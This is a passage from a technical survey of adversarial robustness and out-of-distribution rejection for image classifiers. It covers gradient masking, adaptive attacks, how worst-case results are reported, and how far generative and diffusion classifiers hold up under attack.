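A better search might raise the 0.35 to 0.55, which would prove a failure at the threshold of 0.50. A tighter calculation might lower the 0.60 to 0.45, which would rule out a failure. Only one of these can happen, because the true maximum lies between the two numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network whose certified bound for the chimpanzee photograph is 22.7% over the whole ball, not far above the 10% that a ten-class network gives when it is completely unsure.

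Without a certificate, evidence about a classifier's worst-case performance is only as strong as the search for the worst input. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe standard attacks as a workable substitute for the true worst case, and warn that a model may improve against those attacks without improving in the worst case. When they used gradient-free optimisers as attacks, the accuracy of several recently proposed defences fell to nearly zero.

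### When gradients mislead the search

Falsely reassuring results usually come from gradient masking, where bad inputs exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. These defences aimed to keep labels correct or detect attacks when an attacker perturbs real images. Seven relied on some form of masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partially.

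Gradients can fail to guide the search for three reasons. A gradient may be missing or wrong because the system contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may be random because the system makes random choices. It may also vanish or explode because the computation is very deep, as when a system runs an optimisation loop on each input before classifying it.

PixelDefend, one of the seven, used a generative model called a PixelCNN to move each input towards a nearby image of higher density, then classified the result. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and considered an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% by running the system unchanged on the forward pass but replacing the PixelCNN step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

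The search can also fail when it starts from an OOD input. Far from the training data, every ReLU unit in a layer can be inactive at once. The output is then constant and the gradient is exactly zero, so the search stays where it started. A classifier is unlikely to be this flat around a real photograph, because it has to give different outputs for nearby images of other classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had this problem with their MNIST networks, where random starts within the large ball often landed in flat regions. They tried starting within 0.01 of the original image and raising the image's contrast as far as the ball allowed. When a step failed to raise confidence, they went back and halved the step size. They also started searches from the worst images found for other networks, which exposed failures that the direct search had missed. They warn that the results may still make some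 methods look better than they are.

For a random classifier, a search has to raise the average objective,

E[log pᵣ(t|x)],

where r stands for the random choices. In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs at each step. Athalye and colleagues used ten runs against a defence that randomly switched off units, and its accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation of 0.031.

Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with a detector that switched units off at random and rejected inputs whose predictions varied. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the problem to their objective, which depended on probabilities and was badly scaled. An attack with a new objective, averaged over many fixed versions of the network, succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

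Several symptoms suggest that a search has failed rather than that the classifier is safe. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single gradient step does better than many steps;
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them;
- random sampling finds bad inputs that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger allowed region does not make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images.

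The last has a direct counterpart for OOD inputs. If the ball is large enough to contain a photograph that the classifier labels with 99% confidence, a search that stays below 99% has missed the maximum.

These checks can expose a weak search, but a search that passes them can still miss the worst input. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and cannot be automated.

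### Reporting the result

The simplest summary is the success rate, the share of searches that end with an input the system accepts and labels confidently. A strict enough threshold makes any attack fail by rejecting nearly everything. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of real images.

When researchers run several attacks, they should take the worst result for each image before averaging, as Athalye and colleagues advise. If one attack succeeds on the first two of four images and another succeeds on the last two, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on all four.

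Mean maximum confidence needs no threshold, but it can hide high-confidence failures. Suppose searches against one ten-class classifier always end at a confidence of 0.5, while searches against another end at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 otherwise. Both means are 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.7, the first classifier rejects every input the searches find and the second accepts half.

Adversarial AUROC replaces the score of each OOD image with the worst score the search found near it. In the earlier example with 20 in-distribution and four OOD images, the OOD confidences were 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.999, and the AUROC was 0.71. If a search raises the first three to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.995, the in-distribution image has the higher confidence in 37 of the 80 pairs, and the adversarial AUROC is 0.46. A better search could only lower this number, so the adversarial AUROC is an upper bound on the true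 worst-case AUROC. Replacing the search results with certified bounds on confidence gives a guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower bound on the true worst case.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report all three for CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD images and a radius of 0.01.

| Training | AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
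| Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on outliers | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Training to lower the certified bound | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

Outlier Exposure has the best ordinary AUROC but the worst adversarial one. For the network trained on certified bounds, the worst-case AUROC lies between about 0.42 and 0.48, although the search covered only 1,000 of the 10,000 OOD images. For the network adversarially trained on outliers, it lies between 0 and 0.745. The guaranteed AUROC of 0 means only that the certified bounds were too loose to show anything, not that the network fails. These are ordinary classifiers that reject on confidence, but the same calculation works for a density score.

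Ties can also distort the AUROC, which usually counts a tie as half a success. A classifier that gives every input a confidence of exactly 1 therefore gets 0.5, although it separates nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest giving ties no credit, which lowers that classifier's score to 0. The change made no difference to their own results.

Their searches changed only the OOD images. An attacker could also perturb in-distribution images to lower the classifier's confidence, so that the system rejects inputs it should accept. In the four-image example, if such an attack pushed nine of the eighteen most confident in-distribution images below 0.60, the adversarial AUROC would fall from 0.46 to 0.24, with no further change to the OOD images. Adversarial AUROCs reported at the same radius in two papers can therefore measure different things, depending on whether the attacker could alter only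 one set of images or both.

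## Do class-conditional likelihood models withstand such a search?

Generative classifiers, which estimate a separate density p(x|y) for each class, resist attacks fairly well on handwritten digits but badly on small photographs. Researchers have attacked versions built from autoencoders and from normalising flows, but almost all of the attacks perturbed real images, so there is little evidence on searches that start from noise.

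### Classifying digits by reconstructing them

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, designed a classifier partly to avoid distal adversarials. Their analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model has one variational autoencoder per digit. The decoder for class c turns a short code z into an image G_c(z), and the model searches for the code whose image best matches the input x. The score for class c is

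ℓ_c(x) = constant + max over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)],

where σ² is a fixed variance and the penalty grows as z becomes less like a typical code. For each class, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

An ordinary softmax over these scores would still be overconfident far from the data, like the two-Gaussian classifier at x = 10, because it depends only on differences between scores. Schott and colleagues therefore add an offset η to every term:

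p(y|x) = [exp(αℓ_y) + η] / Σ_c [exp(αℓ_c) + η].

They fit the scale α by cross-entropy and set η so that the median confidence on real test digits is 0.9. Suppose a real digit gives exp(αℓ) = 1 for its own class and almost 0 for the other nine. Then η = 0.0125 gives a confidence of 0.9. A foreign image might give 10⁻⁶ for the best class and 10⁻¹² for each of the rest. Its confidence would be 0.99999 without the offset η, but is 0.10 with it, the same as a random guess among ten classes.

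The offset thus builds a density check into the confidence. The two formulas imply that an image far enough from everything the ten decoders can produce must get a confidence close to 0.1. This argument does not cover images near a decoder's output, and a decoder may produce shapes that nobody would call a digit. The offset also needs scores that decrease with distance from the data. When Schott and colleagues used it in ordinary convolutional networks, it did not help with unrecognisable images.

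To test for distal adversarials, Schott and colleagues started from noise and used gradient ascent to raise the confidence in a chosen digit to 0.9. An ordinary network and the best adversarially trained network of the time both reached that level on unrecognisable images. They report that ABS made no confident predictions so far from the data, but their evidence is a single figure with images of the digit 1 and no success rate. ABS also runs an optimisation loop on every input, which prevents direct calculation of its gradients. They acknowledge that this may give it an unfair advantage.

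Their tests on perturbed digits were much more thorough. They used attacks with exact gradients where possible, others with estimated gradients, others that need only the final label, and a new attack that moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. The table shows accuracy after the most effective attack on each digit. The L2 size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

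| Classifier | No attack | L2 size up to 1.5 | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with black-or-white pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is by far the most accurate under the L2 limit, but its accuracy collapses when every pixel can change by 0.3. Rounding each pixel to black or white fixes this but halves its accuracy under the L2 limit. The rounding works because MNIST pixels are already almost black or white, so it would not work on photographs.

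Many of the perturbed digits that fool ABS look like something between two digits, and a person might hesitate over them too. For each digit, Schott and colleagues calculated a perturbation size below which the label cannot change, if the search for the best code finds the true optimum. This bound averages 0.69 over the test set, while their attacks needed a median perturbation of 2.3.

The method is slow because it repeats the search for every class and every input. It also has not scaled well, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of test images correctly.

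### Rejecting images with low likelihood

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, also built classifiers from variational autoencoders, which they call deep Bayes classifiers. These average over ten random codes per class instead of optimising one, so they run much faster than ABS. The paper adds three rejection rules, each with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean training images:

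- Marginal detection rejects x if −log p(x) is too high.
- Logit detection rejects x if −log p(x, ŷ) is too high, where ŷ is the predicted label.
- Divergence detection rejects x if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of class ŷ.

The idea behind logit detection is that an image of a cat should have an unusually low density as a dog. If an attacker gets the classifier to label it "dog", p(x, dog) should be low enough to reveal the attack, unless the image is ambiguous between the two classes.

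The MNIST results supported this idea when the attacks targeted only the label. As the perturbations grew and accuracy fell to zero, the marginal and logit rules caught nearly all the perturbed digits. For photographs, Li and colleagues used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, because two of their classifiers scored below 50% on the full ten classes. On this easier task, both rules failed to detect perturbations of 0.1 per pixel, although these often fooled the classifier and were easy to see.

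Li and colleagues then attacked the detector as well, by adding a penalty for exceeding the rejection threshold. The table shows the results for logit detection on MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.2. The classifier is GBZ, a version that decodes both the image and the label from the same code. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the detector missed.

| Weight on evading the detector | Accuracy | Errors detected | Images misclassified and accepted |
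|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

At a weight of 1, the attack breaks both the classifier and the detector on about a fifth of the digits, far more than the 2.5% or so that GBZ misclassifies without any attack. An attacker who chose the best weight for each digit would do at least as well. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack cannot break both together, because detection falls only as accuracy rises.

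The aeroplane–frog classifiers did worse. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was about 60% for GBZ and 30% for a related version, GBY, and logit detection caught only about 6% and 1%. More than a third of the images were therefore misclassified and undetected with GBZ, and about two thirds with GBY. The results hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the weight from 0.1 to 10,000. They suspect that the attack kept reaching the same "hole", a region close to the real images where the model's density is wrongly high. They attribute this to the squared pixel error in their likelihood, which describes natural images poorly.

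### A nearly perfect model that still fails

A better density model would not necessarily solve this problem. Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a model arbitrarily close to the true distribution can make confident, undetected errors within a short distance of many of its inputs.

Their proof uses two equally common classes in d dimensions. In class 0, a share λ₁ of the inputs is spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, and the rest over a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and 1 + Δ. In class 1, a share λ₂ lies in the same ball, and the rest lies between radius 2 and 3. The model matches the density of class 1 exactly, but it spreads the density of class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

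With d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001, the volume of a ball grows with the 1,000th power of its radius, and 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. The inner ball therefore holds only about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of the larger ball's volume. The model assigns almost no probability to a class 0 input lying there, although one in a thousand does.

The usual measure of a model's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the true log density of a real input exceeds the model's. For a class 0 input in the inner ball, the gap is

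log(0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰) = 95.3 − 6.9 = 88.4 nats.

This error is huge, but only one input in 2,000 is of this kind, so the average is 0.044 nats. Swapping the model and the truth gives a divergence of 0.0005 nats.

The model nevertheless gets the label wrong in the inner ball. The true probability of class 0 there is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) = 0.999, whereas the model gives

1 / (1 + λ₂ × 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

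An attacker can exploit this by moving an input from the shell straight towards the centre until it enters the inner ball, a step of at most 0.1. The correct label is still class 0, but the model is now almost certain of class 1. The density the model assigns to the input also rises by a factor of about 2.5 × 10³⁵, so a rule that rejects low densities accepts it. The attack works on every shell input, and these make up 99.9% of class 0 and therefore 49.95% of all inputs.

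Confident errors with high density fill only a tiny volume here, as was hoped for generative classifiers. But in 1,000 dimensions, a region with almost no volume can still lie within a distance of 0.1 of half the data.

A two-sided test would catch this particular attack. The moved inputs have a much higher density than nearly all real ones, so an upper threshold could reject them while losing only 0.05% of real inputs. Fetaya and colleagues show only that the density of the moved inputs is at least as high as that of the median input. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee based on closeness to the true distribution, but it does not show that models trained on images contain such regions. They also note that the example depends on the geometry of the data and not on how the model learns, which leaves open whether real failures come from the models or the data.

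### How much a label is worth

Fetaya and colleagues also argue that maximum-likelihood training does little to make a model predict labels correctly. As in JEM training, the loss splits into a density part, −log p(x), and a label part, −log p(y|x). A model that always predicts probability 1/C for each of C classes has a label loss of log C, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. The density part is nearly 11,000 bits, at about 3.5 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, so perfect label predictions would reduce the total loss by only about 0.03%.

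The Glow-based flow classifiers of Fetaya and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10. Trained on likelihood alone, the model classified only 56.8% of test images correctly, at 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a classification loss (the "reweighted" version) raised accuracy to 83.2%, and also reserving a small part of the flow's output for the label (the "split" version) raised it to 84.0%. But the density estimates worsened to 3.54 and 3.53 bits per dimension, respectively. Even the smaller gap adds up to about 184 bits per image, more than 50 times the information a label can carry, so choosing a model by likelihood alone would favour the poor classifier. Heavier-tailed distributions, softened labels and an added adversarial loss brought little or no improvement.

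The same imbalance undermines logit detection. For a classifier to give the correct label a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough that log p(x|y) for that label exceeds every other by

log C + log[(1 − δ)/δ].

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this gap is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give it as "about 6", in base-10 logarithms.) Likelihoods vary far more than that between photographs. Their CIFAR-10 threshold of 4 bits per dimension is more than 1,400 bits above the average negative log-likelihood of a test image, yet it rejects 21.4% of real test images. A cat image that is 20 bits less likely under the dog class than under the cat class can therefore still have an ordinary likelihood for a dog, judged by this threshold. When Fetaya and colleagues compared the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one, the images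 paired with wrong labels were not outliers.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the GBZ classifier. Its score for each class sums four terms, including one for how well the code reconstructs the image and one for how well it predicts the label. Only the label term differed much between classes, so the fit to the image had little influence on the decision. Attacking only the label term cut accuracy below 5% on MNIST and on a CIFAR-10 version.

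### Attacking the flow classifiers

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their reweighted and split classifiers with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, and the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's decisions. They ran each attack once against the label alone and once against both the label and the density threshold. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong label on an image that passed the threshold, with the reweighted classifier first and the split classifier second.

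| Attack | Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Label | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Boundary | Label | 43%, 36% | 67%, 72% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Label and density | 17%, 14% | 6%, 3% |
| Boundary | Label and density | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The L2 limit was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 33/255 shifts each pixel value by about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would notice. The adapted boundary attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within that limit, even though the threshold rejected a fifth of real photographs.

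The same adapted attack succeeded on 0% of MNIST digits, but the simpler boundary attack, which ignored the detector, got past it on 43% and 36%. An attacker could use either one, so at least those shares of digits were vulnerable. The adapted attack probably failed because it has to stay in the accepted region from its starting image to its target, whereas the simpler attack can pass through rejected images and sometimes ends on an accepted one.

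At the same L2 limit, the ABS model of Schott and colleagues mislabelled 20% of digits without rejecting any. It therefore looks like the stronger MNIST classifier, although the two teams ran different attacks.

### Blends of two images

Fetaya and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring what lies between two real images. They took pairs from different classes, chose only images that the model classified correctly and accepted, and mixed them pixel by pixel:

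x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, with α between 0 and 1.

On MNIST, the density fell as soon as the blend moved away from either digit. Only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the density threshold at all 100 sampled values of α. On CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted every blend of the 1,179 pairs tested. These blends had a slightly higher average density than the real photographs, which fits the earlier finding that flows assign higher density to images with less pixel variance. The prediction also changed smoothly from one class to the other, whereas on MNIST both class probabilities dropped quickly in between.

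This matters for ordinary use as well as for attacks, because the blends required no optimisation. A density check ought to flag a faint frog laid over a faint aeroplane as unusual, but this check accepted all the blends while rejecting 21.4% of real photographs.

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset to isolate the cause. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits are unchanged, so the label is still easy to predict, but the density is much harder to model. The classifier reached 98% accuracy at 4.58 bits per dimension, compared with 99% at 1.10 on plain MNIST. As with CIFAR-10, the densities of blended images did not fall between those of the two real images.

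Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from variation unrelated to the class. On plain MNIST, the label determines most of the pixels, so the model assigns a low likelihood to an image that is half 4 and half 9. In a photograph, the label "cat" does not determine the pose, lighting or background, which account for most of the likelihood. The result also shows that high accuracy does not indicate a useful density check.

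They saw similar behaviour in a PixelCNN++ classifier, so the problem is not specific to flows. The 2026 finding that very different architectures all give simpler images higher density also suggests this, although it did not involve class-conditional models.

### A generative classifier for ImageNet

All of these classifiers worked on tiny images with ten classes at most. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained one on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels. They used an invertible network with a layout similar to ResNet-50 and about twice its computing cost. The network maps images to a space with one Gaussian per class, and its training loss is

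density loss + β × classification loss.

A larger β gives more weight to the label. The table shows the effect on accuracy, density and the detection of corrupted images.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Average AUROC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
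| ∞ (label only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

(For β = 1, the published average is 0.679, but the fifteen separate scores behind it average 0.756.)

The trade-off between likelihood and accuracy is steeper on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A label among 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, while an image has 150,528 pixel values. Going from β = 0 to β = 1 adds 1.75 bits per value, or about 263,000 bits per image, and the classifier is still ten percentage points less accurate than a ResNet-50. Mackowiak and colleagues consider β = 2 the best compromise.

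Their detector uses a single-image version of the two-sided typicality test. At β = 2, it separated clean images from noisy ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 and from foggy ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But it scored 0.31 on snow, 0.43 on frost and 0.44 on changes in brightness, all worse than guessing. The corrupted photographs still show ImageNet objects, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would reject an object from an unknown class.

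When the classifier was at least 99.7% confident, it was wrong about 1.2% of the time at β = 2, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet-50. Fooling it also took perturbations about twice as large. However, it was no better at classifying corrupted images, which contradicts what earlier work on simpler data had suggested.

Mackowiak and colleagues then modified the attack to penalize detection, using two weights for the penalty. The detector still caught many perturbed images in some settings, and the attack needed even larger perturbations. But all nine settings were versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the CIFAR-10 flows, attacks of this kind mostly failed, while the boundary attack always succeeded. The ImageNet results therefore do not show that the detector is robust, and Mackowiak and colleagues say only that their classifier does not fully prevent attacks.

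### Modelling features or logits instead of pixels

If irrelevant pixel detail is the problem, a generative classifier could instead model features that contain less of it. Li and colleagues tried this on the full CIFAR-10 task, training their autoencoders on features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network. Accuracy rose to around 90%, and logit detection worked much better than it had on pixels, at least against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

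Tramèr and colleagues defeated this classifier together with its divergence detector. Their attack takes a real photograph x_t from another class and perturbs the input until its features match:

minimise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖² over x′, with every pixel value within 8/255 of its original.

Here Φ(x) stands for the VGG16 features. The attack succeeded every time. On the MNIST version, which works on pixels, similar attacks with changes of up to 0.3 succeeded about 90% of the time. The failures came from the classifier's randomness, which makes it mislabel even some unperturbed digits in 5% to 10% of attempts. When the random codes were fixed, a related attack succeeded on every digit.

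Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the marginal or logit rules, but on the CIFAR-10 version those rules also use only the image's features. An input whose features exactly matched those of a real photograph would get that photograph's likelihood, regardless of its pixels. In practice the match is only approximate, so a strict likelihood threshold might still catch some of the attacks.

Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, models only the ten logits of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. A small network maps the logits to a new representation with one Gaussian per class. With a ResNet-18, the method kept accuracy at 95.0% and rejected 98.4% of house-number images, along with 4.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. Flows trained on pixels assign higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Wang's method also rejected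 an average of 41% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy rose from 74% on all the corrupted images to 89% on those it accepted.

Wang reports no attack aimed at the rejection rule, and logits may be even easier to imitate than features. Tramèr and colleagues matched the logits of real images to attack a different detector, which checks how a CIFAR-10 classifier's logits change when noise is added. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the resulting images. When the attack also made the images stable under noise, the detector caught none. Matching logits is harder on adversarially trained networks, so Wang's method might resist such attacks better if it used one.

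An attacker could start the same kind of search from an out-of-distribution input, such as noise or an image of a house number, and try to match the features or logits of a real photograph. Tramèr and colleagues started only from real test images, so their success rates do not measure how often this would work.

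## Do diffusion classifiers reject foreign inputs any better?

Diffusion models generate more realistic photographs than the flows and autoencoders used in earlier generative classifiers, and classifiers built on them still label images correctly under much stronger attacks. But the diffusion models' density scores fail on some of the same pairs of image datasets as those of the earlier models.

### Classifying by removing noise

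Training a diffusion model starts by mixing an image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε,

where a larger t means less image and more noise. A network receives x_t, t and a label y, and predicts ε. Its average squared error bounds the class density from below:

log p(x|y) ≥ constant − average of w_t ‖prediction(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²,

with a weight w_t for each noise level. To classify an image, the system adds noise at many levels, runs the network under every label and picks the label with the smallest average error.

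Chen, Dong and colleagues (*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, 2023) turn these errors into probabilities by applying a softmax to their negatives. This is Bayes' rule, assuming the classes are equally common and using the bound in place of the density. They point out that the result is also an energy-based model, where the error under label y is the joint energy, just as the negative logit is in a JEM.

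Suppose the errors for a photograph, averaged over its 3,072 pixel values, are 0.101 for cat, 0.104 for dog and 0.105 for horse. The classifier picks "cat", whose error is 3% lower than dog's. With all weights equal to 1, the gap between cat and dog totals 9.2 nats over the whole image, which gives "cat" a confidence of 0.9999. A softmax over the per-pixel averages would give only 0.334. The 2023 formula uses the total, while a follow-up, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), divides by the number of pixel values. Both formulas give the same label, but a confidence threshold that suits one will not work for the other.

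Rejection depends on the overall level of the errors. A foreign image with errors of 0.301, 0.304 and 0.305 gets the same label and confidence as the photograph, so rejecting it requires a limit on the error itself, say 0.15. But smooth images are easy to denoise, so a smooth foreign image might have errors of 0.021, 0.024 and 0.025, which fall under the limit.

The errors also vary with the noise drawn. Suppose a second draw raises all three errors by 0.008, to 0.109, 0.112 and 0.113. "Cat" still has the lowest error if every label is tested on the same draw. But if "cat" is tested on the second draw and "dog" on the first, "dog" has the lower error, 0.104 against 0.109. Chen and colleagues (2024) identify this variance as the main reason diffusion classifiers need so many network evaluations. When they used the same noisy images for every class, they needed only eight noise levels on CIFAR-10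 to avoid losing accuracy.

Sharing the noise does not help with rejection. With a limit of 0.105, the system accepts the cat photograph on the first draw and rejects it on the second, because the limit stays fixed when the noise changes. A density check therefore needs averaging over more draws than choosing a label does.

### How robust is the label?

The Robust Diffusion Classifier in the 2023 paper adjusts each image before classifying it, taking five gradient steps that lower the model's error without using a label. These steps move the image towards higher density while keeping each pixel value within 8/255 of the original. Chen and colleagues tested the classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and with a separate attack that warps the image slightly. The table gives accuracy and the time per image on one GPU.

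| Classifier | No attack | Every pixel by up to 8/255 | L2 size up to 0.5 | Warping | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure (denoising, then an ordinary network) | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 |
| SBGC (density from a score-based model) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
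| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 1.43 |

The last classifier is faster than the plain one because a modified network predicts the noise for all ten classes at once.

Without the extra step, the diffusion classifier is only half as accurate as the adversarially trained network under the 8/255 attack. SBGC, which also obtains class densities from a model trained to remove noise, has no robustness, so a generative model of this type is not enough to make a classifier robust. The training loss seems to matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues trained their modified network with cross-entropy instead of denoising, it reached 82% accuracy but 0% under attack.

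The warping attack did not change the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy. That could be real robustness, or the attack could have been too weak. The same paper reports that weaker attacks had overstated the robustness of DiffPure. Its published accuracy was 71.3% at 8/255, but a better attack, which used exact gradients averaged over DiffPure's random noise, cut this to 44.5%.

For their own method, Chen and colleagues mostly approximated the gradient through the extra step, because computing it exactly takes too much memory. They could check the approximation only when they reduced the extra step from five gradient steps to one. Accuracy was then 69.5% with the exact gradient and 69.9% with the approximate one. The gradients also varied little from run to run, so the model's randomness is not obviously masking them.

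The diffusion classifier's lead over adversarial training depends on the dataset. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, the diffusion classifier scored 53.1% and adversarial training scored 42.7%. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the scores were 58.4% and 56.6%, a difference of four or five images.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a better diffusion model would remove the remaining errors, because the mathematically optimal one reached 100% accuracy under attack. But that optimal model stores the test images as well as the training images. It labels an input by its distance from the stored examples, and a slightly perturbed test image is closest to its own original. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a diffusion model would classify photographs it hasn't stored.

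### Proofs about the label

The 2024 paper replaces attacks with certified bounds, using a technique called randomised smoothing. The system classifies thousands of copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If that label wins at least a share p_A of the copies and every other label at most p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below

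R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. An ordinary classifier copes badly with such noisy copies, while a diffusion model has trained on them.

The table shows how many images the method classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the given size. The shares come from sampling, so each guarantee holds only with high probability.

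| Dataset | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

A change of 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.74, beyond every radius in the table, so the proofs do not cover the harshest attack in the earlier test. They are also very expensive. Ten thousand noisy copies, 100 to 1,000 noise levels and ten classes make 10 million to 100 million network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. (Chen and colleagues give figures ten times higher, which do not match their own settings.)

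A certificate of this kind does not help with rejection either. It shows only that the label is stable, so a foreign image gets the same certificate as a real cat if nearly all of its noisy copies are classified as "cat".

### Correcting the likelihood bound

The simplest rejection score for a diffusion model is the bound on log p(x), computed without a label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.091 for this score on CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers, about the same as Glow's.

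Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trace this failure to the low noise levels. There the network only has to recover fine detail, which is easy in a simple image whatever it shows. Their correction is

score = error at low noise levels − error at all noise levels,

and a high score counts as in-distribution. Suppose a photograph has errors of 0.30 at low noise and 0.12 overall, and a house number has 0.20 and 0.08. The overall error favours the house number, but the scores are 0.18 and 0.12, which favours the photograph.

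For clothing against handwritten digits, the correction raised AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.964 at best. That starting value is hard to reconcile with Heng and colleagues' 0.091. Goodier and Campbell measure absolute rather than squared errors and give more weight to high noise levels, which may explain some of the difference. But they report that house numbers have a lower average error than photographs at all noise levels, which would normally put the AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the ranking would change 0.941 to 0.059, so a flipped sign is one possible explanation.

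Goodier and Campbell tested only these two pairs, and in both the foreign images are the simpler ones. The correction could backfire when the foreign images are more complex, because their large error at low noise raises their score. Heng and colleagues saw this happen with a different correction, the one based on compressed file size. It scored 0.921 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers when applied to a diffusion model, but 0.080 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

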